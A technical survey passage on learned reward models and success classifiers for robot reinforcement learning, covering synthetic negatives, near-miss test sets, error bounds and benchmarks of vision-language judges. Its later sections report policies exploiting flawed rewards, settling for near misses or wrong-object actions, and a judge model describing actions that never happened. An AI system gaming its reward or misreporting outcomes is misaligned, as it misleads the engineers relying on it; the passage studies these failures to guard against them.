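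In Zhao and colleagues' setup, an attempt ends as soon as the classifier accepts a state. A false positive is easy to notice because the robot stops with the task unfinished. The operator can catch a half-inserted module that scored 0.95, even if a seated one scored 0.99 a minute earlier. They can also report a success that the classifier rejected, which RAQ's rule tends to miss. However, someone has to watch continuously. Zhao and colleagues tested the full system on eight tasks, including USB insertion, but didn't measure how much the corrections contributed.

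*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires even less of the operator, who only confirms successes. The system treats every unconfirmed frame as a provisional negative. Suppose the classifier scores a half-inserted module above 0.95 for two frames in a row. The robot receives a reward of 1 and the attempt ends, but if the operator does nothing, the image still enters the classifier's training data as a failure. This produces a hard negative without asking the operator a question, and the classifier's own predictions can never become positive labels.

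The weakness is that silence doesn't always mean failure. The operator may be slow or distracted, or the classifier may end a successful attempt before the operator has confirmed it. In each case, a real success becomes a negative, as in VICE. Zhang and colleagues express the bias as

Pr(confirmed | image) = q × Pr(success | image),

where q is now the probability that the operator confirms a success that looks like this image. If q is the same everywhere, the classifier's scores are too low but still rank states correctly. If it varies, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the operator confirms 80% of successes when the slot is in clear view but only 30% when the arm hides it. A clear image with a 50% chance of success then gets a value of 0.40, higher than the 0.30 for a hidden but certain success.

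Several safeguards keep the classifier from changing too abruptly. The system tests each new version on labeled frames held out from training and rejects it unless its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and negatives, is above 92%. It then moves the active classifier only a tenth of the way toward the new one. The accuracy test can't detect the bias, because the held-out labels come from the same confirmations. Unlike RAQ, the system leaves past rewards unchanged. This gives the policy a stable history to learn from, but rewards from old false positives remain in the buffer.

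Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether the classifier could adapt to new lighting. On RAM insertion, their full system succeeded in all 60 trials under changed lighting, compared with 43% for HIL-SERL. Only the full system also trained on artificially relit images, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the updated classifier.

They tested the classifier's contribution separately on two other tasks, again under changed lighting. Without the updates, the success rate fell from 93% to 70% at pushing candy and from 73% to 47% at putting away a medicine box. Each figure comes from one selected policy. Changed lighting can make a classifier miss successes as well as accept failures, so the drops could reflect either error or both.

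## Making negatives from recordings of successful runs

Teams building one reward model for hundreds of tasks usually start from recordings made by other laboratories, nearly all of which show success. If a written instruction defines the goal, the same recordings can also serve as examples of failure, because a robot that completed one task correctly did not complete many others.

### Why robot datasets contain few failures

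Someone training a language model can find or generate bad text cheaply and in any quantity. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that a robot has to produce its failures in real time, on hardware it may damage. Most robot policies also learn by imitation, so people who assemble public datasets keep only the expert demonstrations.

*RoboReward* draws on a collection of this kind, Open X-Embodiment, which holds about a million demonstrations, each with a written instruction, from 22 types of robot. The researchers used up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in the collection and counted every one as a complete success. Their only source of natural failures was RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies, watch the attempts and score each one from 0 to 100.

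### Changing the instruction or the ending

When the task is given as a written instruction, the label applies to the recording and the instruction together, so changing either one can change the label. Lin and colleagues used this to turn failures into successes by replacing the goal with the image the robot had reached, while *RoboReward* turns successes into failures.

Its main method, counterfactual relabeling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to place the pepper on the shelf, the same video would show partial progress, since the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction had been to clean the pot, it would show no success at all. The pipeline produces such instructions in four steps:

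1. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. The same model plans alternative tasks that the video would fail to different degrees.
3. Qwen3, a smaller language model, writes one command for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks that the commands refer to things in the video and that the scores fit. If they don't, the pipeline discards the set and generates a new one.

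The other method, negative clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at fixed points early, midway and late in the run. GPT-5 mini checks these examples too.

Both methods score only the final state, on the same five-point scale. The right-hand column shows the scale applied to the instruction "insert the module fully into the slot nearest the processor".

| Score | Final state | Memory-module example |
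|---|---|---|
| 1, no success | No change relevant to the goal | The robot has moved a cable and left the module alone |
| 2, minimal progress | A small but insufficient change | The robot holds the module above the board |
| 3, partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The module is fully seated in the wrong slot |
| 4, near completion | Right region and intent, but one minor requirement unmet | The module is in the right slot, slightly crooked |
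| 5, perfect completion | All requirements met | The module is fully seated in the right slot |

The difference between a 3 and a 4 depends on which requirements count as minor. The prompts treat small placement or orientation errors as minor, along with failing to release the object. By that rule, a module that sits 1 mm too high could score 4. But the purpose of the task is to seat the module, so a 3 would be just as defensible.

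Relabeling follows the rule for staging near misses by changing one condition and keeping everything else the same. The same video appears in training with a score of 5 under one instruction and 1 under another, so the model cannot predict the score from the lighting, the gripper's position, the bend of the cable or any other feature of the video alone. It has to compare the video with the instruction.

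Relabeling a run with a new instruction doesn't change what the robot did. A recording of a module going into the neighboring slot becomes a wrong-slot failure when the new instruction names the slot nearest the processor, but it still ends with the module fully inserted. Clipping the recording can produce an example of a half-inserted module if the cut comes while the module is partly in the slot. If a run lasts ten seconds and the module is partly inserted for half a second near the end, clips that stop a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through would all end with the module still above the board. A cut at a random moment would have a 5% chance of landing in that half second.

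For a classifier that judges single images, clipping adds nothing new, because recipes such as HIL-SERL's already label the frames before success as failures.

### What the generated negatives added

The finished dataset contains 54,135 examples. The researchers used 45,072 of them to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Another 2,831, each checked by a person, became a benchmark. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores.

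To find out what each kind of data contributed, the researchers retrained the 4B model twice with part of the data missing:

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any generated negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The generated negatives greatly improved the overall benchmark score but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The overall score is an average over 23 groups of recordings. RoboArena is one, and the other 22 consist of Open X-Embodiment demonstrations and negatives that the same pipeline made from them. Most of the improvement is therefore on failures constructed in the same way as the training examples.

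When trained without the generated negatives, the model also did worse than it had before this training, when its overall error was 1.032. The likely reason is that every Open X-Embodiment video in that training set had a score of 5, so the model could learn to recognize the laboratory instead of the outcome. The generated negatives helped partly by removing this correlation between laboratory and score, which the researchers' choice of data had introduced.

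All three training sets included more than 7,300 real RoboArena attempts, and the model may already have learned most of what it could about that robot from them, so the RoboArena column doesn't prove that generated negatives are useless on real failures. A more informative test would leave RoboArena out of the training data and keep the generated negatives, but the researchers didn't run one. They argue from the table that real failures from a single type of robot don't prepare a model for other robots and scenes. That seems right, although the benchmark can't show how well generated negatives would prepare a model for real failures with those other robots and scenes.

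Mean absolute error also doesn't distinguish the mistakes that matter most for a policy. Scoring a 4 as a 5 adds as much error as scoring a 2 as a 3, but only the first labels a near miss as a finished task.

### Results on a real arm

The researchers also used the 8B model as the reward for a WidowX robot arm. The arm's policy had learned from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then adjusted it for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. For comparison, they trained the same policy with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and with a person's judgment, which was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

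| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, RoboReward had ten successes and Gemini had two. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that wide would appear only about 1% of the time. The person had fifteen successes to RoboReward's ten, a gap that would appear by chance about 19% of the time, so its size is uncertain.

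Gemini misjudged some attempts that were near misses in the strict sense. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the toy monkey still hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, it reported that the gripper had lowered the monkey onto the towel. It also gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, and it described a grasp and a pull that had not happened. The researchers suspect that, given partial evidence, the model fills in how such a task usually goes.

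Relabeling in *RoboReward* would do little to address the hanging monkey case, because the prompts don't allow new commands for scores 2 to 4 to mention whether the gripper lets go. Negatives that depend on whether the gripper lets go therefore have to come from clipped videos or from RoboArena.

### Whether a near miss should earn partial credit

A success classifier must label a half-inserted module a failure, but a five-point progress scale allows a score of 3 or 4. The researchers chose the scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict binary success, continuous progress, or progress in five steps, then trained policies using each version's output as the reward. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but the learned binary reward did much worse.

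Policies learned well from the true success signal, which was also a plain 1 or 0, so the problem was in learning to predict success, not in giving no reward for unfinished work. One plausible explanation is that an error changes the reward more on a two-point scale. Mistaking a near miss for a success shifts it by the full range, from 0 to 1, while scoring a 4 as a 5 shifts it by a quarter of the range.

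Partial credit has its own danger, which doesn't depend on any error by the model. Suppose the robot can reliably leave the module slightly crooked in the right slot, for a score of 4. If it presses harder, it seats the module with probability q and otherwise tilts it badly, for a score of 2. Pressing is then worth

5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q

on average, which exceeds 4 only if q is above two thirds. A policy that succeeds on half of its presses earns 3.5 by pressing and 4 by stopping, so training teaches it to stop. With a reward of 1 for a seated module and 0 for anything else, pressing would be the better choice at any q above 0. The researchers don't report whether any of their policies settled for a 4.

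An engineer can reduce this risk by raising the reward for the last step. If a 5 earned 10 points and the other scores stayed as they are, pressing would have a higher expected reward than stopping once q passed one quarter. Rewarding only a 5 removes the incentive to stop but may leave the robot with too little to learn from, as happened with SOLE-R1's strict rewards. Even so, a model trained on five-step scores might judge success more accurately than one trained on two labels. The simulated experiment didn't include that combination.

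A further possibility is to reward changes in progress, as Nie and colleagues do. Let Φ(s) be the estimated progress in state s. If each step earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, the terms cancel from one step to the next, and the discounted total over T steps is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the engineer sets Φ to 0 at the end of every attempt, this total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does. The policy still gets feedback on its progress at each step, but it gains nothing by stopping at a near miss, and a separate reward for completion determines which behavior is best. This method requires an estimate of progress at every step, whereas the RoboReward models learned to score whole attempts.

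### Borrowing instructions from other recordings

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) relabels recordings more simply, without a scale or a model to write new commands. It pairs each successful recording with the instruction from a different task in the same category. A video of a robot lifting the red block becomes a failure when the instruction is to lift the blue one, as does a video of a robot turning a block to the right when the instruction is to turn it left. Half of the examples keep the correct instruction and count as successes.

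Borrowed instructions are less likely than generated ones to reveal the label through their wording. In *RoboReward*, every command that Qwen3 writes comes with a score below 5. The prompts ask for the style of the original instruction, but if the wording still differs slightly, a model could lower its score without looking at the video. FailBench, a benchmark for such models, comes with a similar warning that constructed failures leave recognizable traces. In Grislain and colleagues' data, the same instruction appears with videos that fulfill it and with videos that don't, so a model can infer little about the label from the instruction alone.

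Grislain and colleagues built I-FailSense by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on recordings of 34 simulated tasks. They then attached small classifiers to three of the model's internal layers and combined the classifiers' votes with the model's own answer. With one camera view, I-FailSense classified 91% of test examples correctly, compared with 68% for Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model without this training. The published rates imply that I-FailSense accepted about 13% of the mismatched pairs and Qwen2.5-VL about 59%.

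Grislain and colleagues then tested the system on 400 failures from a different simulator. Most were control errors, such as a knife slipping out of the gripper, which the system had never seen in training. It rejected 89% of the 400 failures, while models trained on control errors rejected about 70%. They conclude that learning to check whether a motion matches an instruction also helps a model detect poorly executed motions.

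But this test set contained no successes, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On real recordings, the version trained only in simulation rejected 68% of the successful runs when it had two camera views. If it also tended to reject unfamiliar videos from the other simulator, that tendency accounts for part of the 89%. After the small classifiers were trained further on real recordings, accuracy with two views reached 74%, about the same as the untrained Qwen model's 75%.

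### Comparing recordings instead of scoring them

Real failures are hard to use even when someone has kept the recordings. A program can label a successful run with progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1. In a failed run, the robot may pick up the module, drop it, pick it up again and put it in the wrong slot, so its progress at each moment isn't obvious. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ROBOMETER* by asking only which of two recordings fulfills the instruction better. Their model, Robometer, learns this with the usual cross-entropy loss, where y = 1 now means the first recording is better.

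The comparisons come from three sources:

- **A better and a worse attempt at the same task**, such as a demonstration and a failure that nobody has scored.
- **Recordings of two different tasks**, with the instruction for one of them. The mismatched recording also gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- **A recording and a partly reversed copy**, in which the robot appears to undo its work.

The label of 0 for a mismatched task is stricter than the partial credit in *RoboReward*, where putting a pepper in the wrong place can still earn a 2 or 3. Robometer's training data also include the RoboReward examples, with their scores rescaled. Liang and colleagues reduce every recording to eight frames so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

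Robometer learns from comparisons and also learns to estimate progress and success for each frame. The researchers assembled over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and tested what the comparisons and the failed attempts contributed. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model's final scores ranked failed, middling and successful attempts. τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, τ = 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

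| Training | τ on new simulated tasks | τ on new real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on successful runs only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On real recordings, most of the gain comes from constructed comparisons, and failed runs add a further 0.10. This is better evidence for constructed failures than the RoboReward benchmark provides, because the test attempts came from robots at three institutions, not from the procedure that made the training examples. The jump to 0.92 in simulation is weaker evidence, because Liang and colleagues made both the training and test failures there by adding random noise to the actions of successful runs.

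Some of the failed runs that raised the real-world score were simulated. In the datasets that contain failures or attempts of mixed quality, nearly three quarters of the recordings come from simulators. The experiment therefore shows that failed runs help, but not how much of the improvement came from runs on physical robots.

Liang and colleagues also report that the RoboReward model accepts wrong behavior. When they trained a policy on a real arm, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer as the reward, but only to 55% with RoboReward 4B. They attribute the gap to RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the arm did an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

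That failure is surprising because RoboReward's training data include many attempts that were scored 1 for handling the wrong object. Learning to tell a pepper from a pot in one set of kitchens evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will distinguish objects in a new scene. The comparison isn't neutral, though, because Robometer's developers ran it and chose the smaller of the two RoboReward models. They also used that model to judge success during an attempt, although it had been trained to score finished attempts.

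### The case for collecting real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that constructed negatives can't replace recordings of robots failing. A reversed or shortened success doesn't show how a policy reacts to its own mistakes. A robot that has tilted a memory module may press harder, regrip it or drag it along the slot, and editing a recording of a clean insertion can't reproduce those reactions.

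To support the argument, they tested three reward models on RoboArena attempts that people had scored. One was trained on demonstrations and reversed copies of them, another was GPT-5 with a prompt, and the third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the human scores when the task was picking up and placing objects, and 52% to 62% when it was using tools. Guessing would give 50%. The predicted rewards also kept rising in two further examples, in which one robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid and another spilled nuts beside a plate.

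These results show that current models judge difficult tasks poorly, but they don't show that a lack of real failures is the cause. The three models differ in size, design and training data, and harder tasks may be harder to see. The scoring could also have made the models look worse. Tian and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over each recording, so if attempts differ in length, a slow failure can outscore a quick success.

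Their other experiment addresses the cause more directly by adding examples of failure to the GPT-5 reward model's prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. One version of the prompt described common failures of the task in words, which a language model had condensed from the RoboArena evaluators' comments. A second version added real videos of those failures, and a third also added reward labels for individual frames. Tian and colleagues report that the real videos brought the model's rankings closer to people's preferences and reduced serious false positives compared with descriptions alone.

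Only the prompt changed, so the improvement can't come from a different model or more training. But the examples showed failures of the same tasks the researchers then tested the model on. This is closer to staging near misses for one known task than to using a general model on a new task, and it doesn't show how many failures a training set for hundreds of tasks would need.

Tian and colleagues ask laboratories to release the failed attempts they already have, and also call for better ways to generate synthetic ones. Some failures are too dangerous or expensive to repeat on hardware. For example, teaching a classifier what excessive force looks like could mean cracking a hundred motherboards. Synthetic data can also cover robots and scenes for which no failures exist. RoboArena could not provide that coverage for the RoboReward benchmark because it has only one type of robot.

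For the memory module, existing recordings can supply examples of a module seated in the wrong slot and, if cut at the right moment, examples of unfinished insertions. Examples of a module tilting under pressure have to come from a robot that pressed too hard, or from a simulator that models the contact accurately enough to reproduce the tilt.

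## Testing the classifier before and during policy training

The usual accuracy figures tend not to show whether a classifier trained on near misses has learned to reject them.

### Why average accuracy hides near misses

Suppose a test set for the memory module has 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, and 20 of the negatives show a half-inserted module. A classifier that accepts all 20 and makes no other mistakes classifies 1,180 of the 1,200 images correctly, or 98.3%. A policy trained on its output could still earn the full reward without seating the module.

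Two common alternatives to plain accuracy don't help. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, is 99% here. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Even if all 20 half-inserted modules score higher than every success, the AUROC can still be 0.98, because the other 980 failures score low. As *CriticHack* spells out, the figure is a weighted average,

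AUROC = λ A(near misses) + (1 − λ) A(other failures),

where λ is the share of near misses among the failures and each A is the AUROC against that group alone. With λ = 0.02, the near misses can change the total by at most 0.02.

A model that rejects everything can also get a high plain accuracy if most of the test recordings are failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) examined RoboFAC-7B, a vision-language model for detecting robot failures with a published accuracy of 80.6%. Failures made up 79.7% of its test recordings, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On 30 failures and 30 successes, the model rejected all the failures and 28 of the successes. Its balanced accuracy on these was only 53%, which reveals the problem.

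### Building a near-miss test set

The remedy is a separate test set of near misses, with results for each way of failing. The engineer can stage them from the same list of conditions as the training examples. An invented result for 60 near misses might look like this:

| Failure mode | Near misses tested | Accepted | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module fully seated in the wrong slot | 15 | 0 | 18% |
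| Module level but 1–2 mm too high | 15 | 3 | 44% |
| One end down and the other raised | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| Module pushed up between the fingers | 15 | 1 | 28% |
| All | 60 | 4 | 15% |

The last column gives the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Overall, the classifier accepts 7% of the near misses, but it accepts a fifth of the modules that sit slightly too high. The worst row matters more than the total because a policy can settle into whichever failure gets the most reward.

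The test images should come from recording sessions that aren't in the training set. At ten frames a second, neighboring frames are almost identical, so a random split of the frames leaves nearly every test frame with a close copy in the training set. A classifier can then pass by memorizing. A random split also keeps accidental correlations, such as the lamp in the earlier example, in the test set, so a classifier that relies on them can still score well. A new session on another day, with a fresh grip on the module, is a fairer test.

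The set shouldn't contain only staged failures, because a model can learn to recognize the traces of staging. Three quarters of the failures in *FailBench* happened naturally. For the memory module, the engineer can add failures from early policy attempts, which show the tilts and grips the robot produces.

Labels need checking too. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced the examples with wrong or ambiguous labels. In a set with only 15 near misses per failure mode, the engineer should probably check all of them, because one success mislabeled as a near miss would make a perfect classifier appear to have a 7% error rate on that failure mode.

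### How much a clean result proves

If a classifier accepts a share ρ of all near misses, the chance that it rejects n independent ones is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

A classifier with a 4.9% error rate on near misses has a 5% chance of making no errors on 60 of them. If it makes no errors on 60 near misses, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 5%. For n near misses without an error, the upper bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 error-free near misses. The bound applies only to the kinds of failure in the test. If the classifier makes no errors on 15 examples of one failure mode, its error rate on that mode could still be 18%. Bringing the bound below 5% for each of four modes would take 60 error-free examples of each, or 240 in all.

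These examples have to be independent. If the operator holds the module halfway into the slot for six seconds, the camera records 60 frames, but they are closer to one example than to 60. The operator should lift the module out, grip it again and restage the failure before counting another example.

Error rates per frame can also sound better than they are, because the classifier gets a fresh chance to be wrong at every step. Suppose it accepts only 0.1% of failure frames and an attempt lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success during a failed attempt is

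1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

A policy that succeeds on 5 of 100 attempts would then collect about 17 false rewards and 5 real ones, even though the classifier correctly labels 99.9% of failure frames.

In practice, errors on neighboring frames tend to occur together. If each error lasts for ten frames, the same 0.1% error rate affects only about 2% of failed attempts. An engineer can't tell from the per-frame rate alone which of these cases applies. The rate is also hard to measure precisely enough. Keeping false successes below 1% of attempts would require a per-frame error rate of 0.005% if frames were independent, and confirming that would take about 60,000 independent failure frames without a mistake.

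Testing whole attempts is easier. The engineer runs the classifier over 60 complete failed attempts and counts how many contain at least one accepted frame. If none do, the share of such attempts that would earn a false reward is below about 5%, regardless of how errors cluster within an attempt. This figure applies only to the policy that produced the attempts, so the engineer has to measure it again as the policy changes.

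### Raising the threshold or waiting for several frames

If the classifier accepts some near misses, the quickest fix is to raise its threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.5 might accept 6 of 60 near misses and 59 of 60 successes, while a threshold of 0.95 accepts no near misses but only 42 successes. The stricter setting is probably the better reward, since false positives usually do more harm. But if the 18 rejected successes have something in common, such as a reflection on the slot or an unusual grip, the policy never gets a reward for finishing that way.

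An engineer who picks the threshold using these 60 near misses can't also use them to prove that it works, because the lowest threshold that rejects all 60 will always have zero errors on them. The 5% bound requires a second set of near misses that wasn't used to choose the threshold.

Changing the threshold also can't help when a classifier tends to score failures higher than successes. In *CriticHack*, described later in this section, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and sometimes opened the upper one. The reward model Robometer gave a success probability above 0.6 to 89% of these wrong-drawer attempts but only 73% of the successes. Wrong-drawer attempts also passed more often than successes at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Any threshold strict enough to reject most of the wrong-drawer attempts would have rejected an even larger share of the successes.

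Another option is to require several accepted frames in a row, which works very well against isolated errors. With independent errors at a rate of 0.1%, requiring two frames in a row cuts the share of failed attempts with a false success from 18% to about 0.02%. The rule adds few missed successes if the robot can hold the module in place. When each frame of a seated module has a 90% chance of acceptance, getting three in a row takes about 3.7 frames on average, less than half a second.

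Requiring three accepted frames in a row does little against near misses, because the module can rest halfway into the slot indefinitely. If the classifier accepts 95% of those frames, getting three in a row takes about 3.3 frames on average. The rule therefore hardly delays the false reward, and the policy can learn to collect it by holding still. A longer requirement, such as a full second, does stop the classifier from ending an attempt while the module is passing through the halfway position, but the policy can still learn to pause there.

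### How well current judges recognize failures

An engineer could use a general vision-language model instead of training a classifier for one task. Published tests of these models give a sense of which failures they miss.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to compare images from before and after a robot's action. The model correctly recognized 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones. The paper reports a 9% false-positive rate, which is the share of successes judged as failures. For a success classifier, that is the false-negative rate, and the false-positive rate is the 24% of failures judged as successes.

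The errors differ greatly between kinds of failure. Converted to the share that Guardian accepted as successes, the figures are:

| Kind of execution failure | Accepted as success |
|---|---|
| No progress | 4% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 11% |
| Gripper not closed | 14% |
| Wrong object | 15% |
| Right object, wrong final state or placement | 39% |

A half-inserted module belongs in the last row. The robot has handled the right object and the action looks complete, so only the final position shows the failure. Pacaud and colleagues also had a person read the model's written reasoning for 300 examples. In 68% to 93% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, the first mistake was an inaccurate description of the image, not a faulty conclusion from an accurate one. Better views of the slot may therefore help more than better reasoning. However, most of the failures behind these figures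 were constructed, and they come from the same two datasets as the model's training data.

Navasardyan and colleagues ran Guardian and twelve other models on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources. The best was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. The scores vary widely from one source to another:

| Source and type of failure | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Guardian | Mean of 13 models |
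|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC: deliberate mistakes by an operator | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL: a policy's failures at moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| BridgeData V2: failures constructed from successful runs | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| RoboArena: failures of various policies | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| REASSEMBLE: an operator's failures at precise assembly | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

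The case in the last row is the most similar to inserting a memory module, and no model scored above 0.60 on it. The models did best when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and performed close to chance when success depended on whether two parts had made contact.

Guardian's best result is on failures constructed from BridgeData V2, which also supplied part of its training data. When BridgeData V2 and a source from Guardian's own developers are left out of the average, its mean score falls to 0.596, below the 0.639 of the model it started from. The other four specialized detectors also scored lower than their starting models across the benchmark. These results fit the worry about traces in constructed failures, although familiar robots and kitchens could explain Guardian's advantage on BridgeData V2 just as well.

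Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many errors are false positives. If it equals B, the false-positive rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2(1 − B), which for Gemini's 0.77 means up to 46%. One of the fourteen sources contains only failures, so it gives a false-positive rate directly. Gemini accepted 18 of that source's 30 recordings as successes, or 60%, and accepted 13 in a second run with more deterministic settings. Navasardyan and colleagues also noticed that models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. They base this on an informal reading of mistakes, mostly by one model, and say it has no statistical support.

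Cropping recordings to the part of the scene that decides the outcome improved accuracy slightly. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini draw a rectangle around that part, without telling it the answer, and then judge the cropped recording. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, and balanced accuracy on precise assembly rose from 0.567 to 0.591. A majority vote of the three best models reached only 0.55 on assembly.

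Training on local data can help much more, at least on the robot that supplied it. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 52,600 recorded attempts. On 268 attempts from held-out sessions with a low-cost arm called the SO-101, it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for the model it started from. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups outside its training data, it reached 78.2%, slightly below the starting model's 79.4%. Splitting by session is therefore a fair test for one setup, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will work in another laboratory.

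The same threshold can also correspond to a different actual chance of success in a new setting. Chen found that the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual share of successes was 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 points on the unfamiliar setups, where the model's probabilities were often too low. Chen recommends choosing the threshold with labeled examples from the new setting. Some videos may be impossible to label, however. Of 200 videos from public collections, 65 didn't show clearly enough whether the robot had succeeded.

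Chen doesn't report separate false positive and false negative rates, and didn't train a policy on RoboJev's output. Chen warns that a policy trained with such output as its reward might exploit errors in the reward or end an attempt too early.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

*CriticHack*, by Luo and colleagues (not the HIL-SERL team), tests what happens when a policy does train on such a model. It uses two simulated tasks. In the first, an arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the arm didn't do this and instead pulled the partly open upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. In a wrong-object failure, the robot applies the right action to the wrong thing, much like inserting a memory module into the wrong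 slot.

The simulator recorded which drawer or cube had moved, but the reward models did not receive this information. Each training run started from the same policy and lasted 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with the reward model frozen throughout. The researchers then tested the policy on 512 fixed starting conditions. They trained some policies on Robometer's success probability for the last frame and others on RoboReward-8B's score. A third group used Robometer's published recipe, which adds progress estimates and counts an attempt as over once the success probability passes 0.6. Control policies trained on the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened.

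The starting policy opened the right drawer on 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one on 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

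With each learned reward, the policy opened the wrong drawer about 11 percentage points more often, but an engineer who followed only the success rate would have concluded that all four rewards were working. The task and the learning algorithm are unlikely to explain the difference, because both were the same for the true reward. With three more runs of Robometer and three more of the true reward, the gap in wrong-object failures was 8.3 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 5,000 times.

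The researchers then ran policies from these simulations on a real Franka arm, without further training, 120 times per reward:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size. On the real arm, too, Robometer's policies succeeded more often than the starting policy but made nearly three times as many wrong-object failures.

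Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.85 for distinguishing successes from all failures, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, for distinguishing them from wrong-object failures. Only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. In most of the others the robot had achieved little, so they were easy to recognize.

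To test what Robometer was responding to, the researchers scored the same recordings with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction named the top drawer, recordings of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than recordings of it opening the top drawer (0.60). The scores reflected whether the instruction involved a drawer, but not which drawer it named.

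### When training makes a near miss more common

*CriticHack* shows that a near miss can spread during policy training even if the reward model doesn't score it above successes. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Training replaced low-scoring attempts with higher-scoring ones, including wrong-object failures.

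The argument uses a standard model of reward training, in which the policy π maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting policy π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward. When β is large, the policy changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average of all attempts.

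Suppose, using rounded figures from the drawer task, that 17% of attempts are successes with a score of 0.64, 14% are wrong-object failures with a score of 0.61, and 69% are other failures with a score of 0.18. With β = 0.5, the factors are about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, successes rise to 29% and other failures drop to 48%. Wrong-object failures also rise, to 23%, even though they score lower than successes.

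With stronger training, the very highest scores matter most, so success can fall if near misses receive those scores. This happened in a simpler setup where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each producing different movements. In one Robometer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

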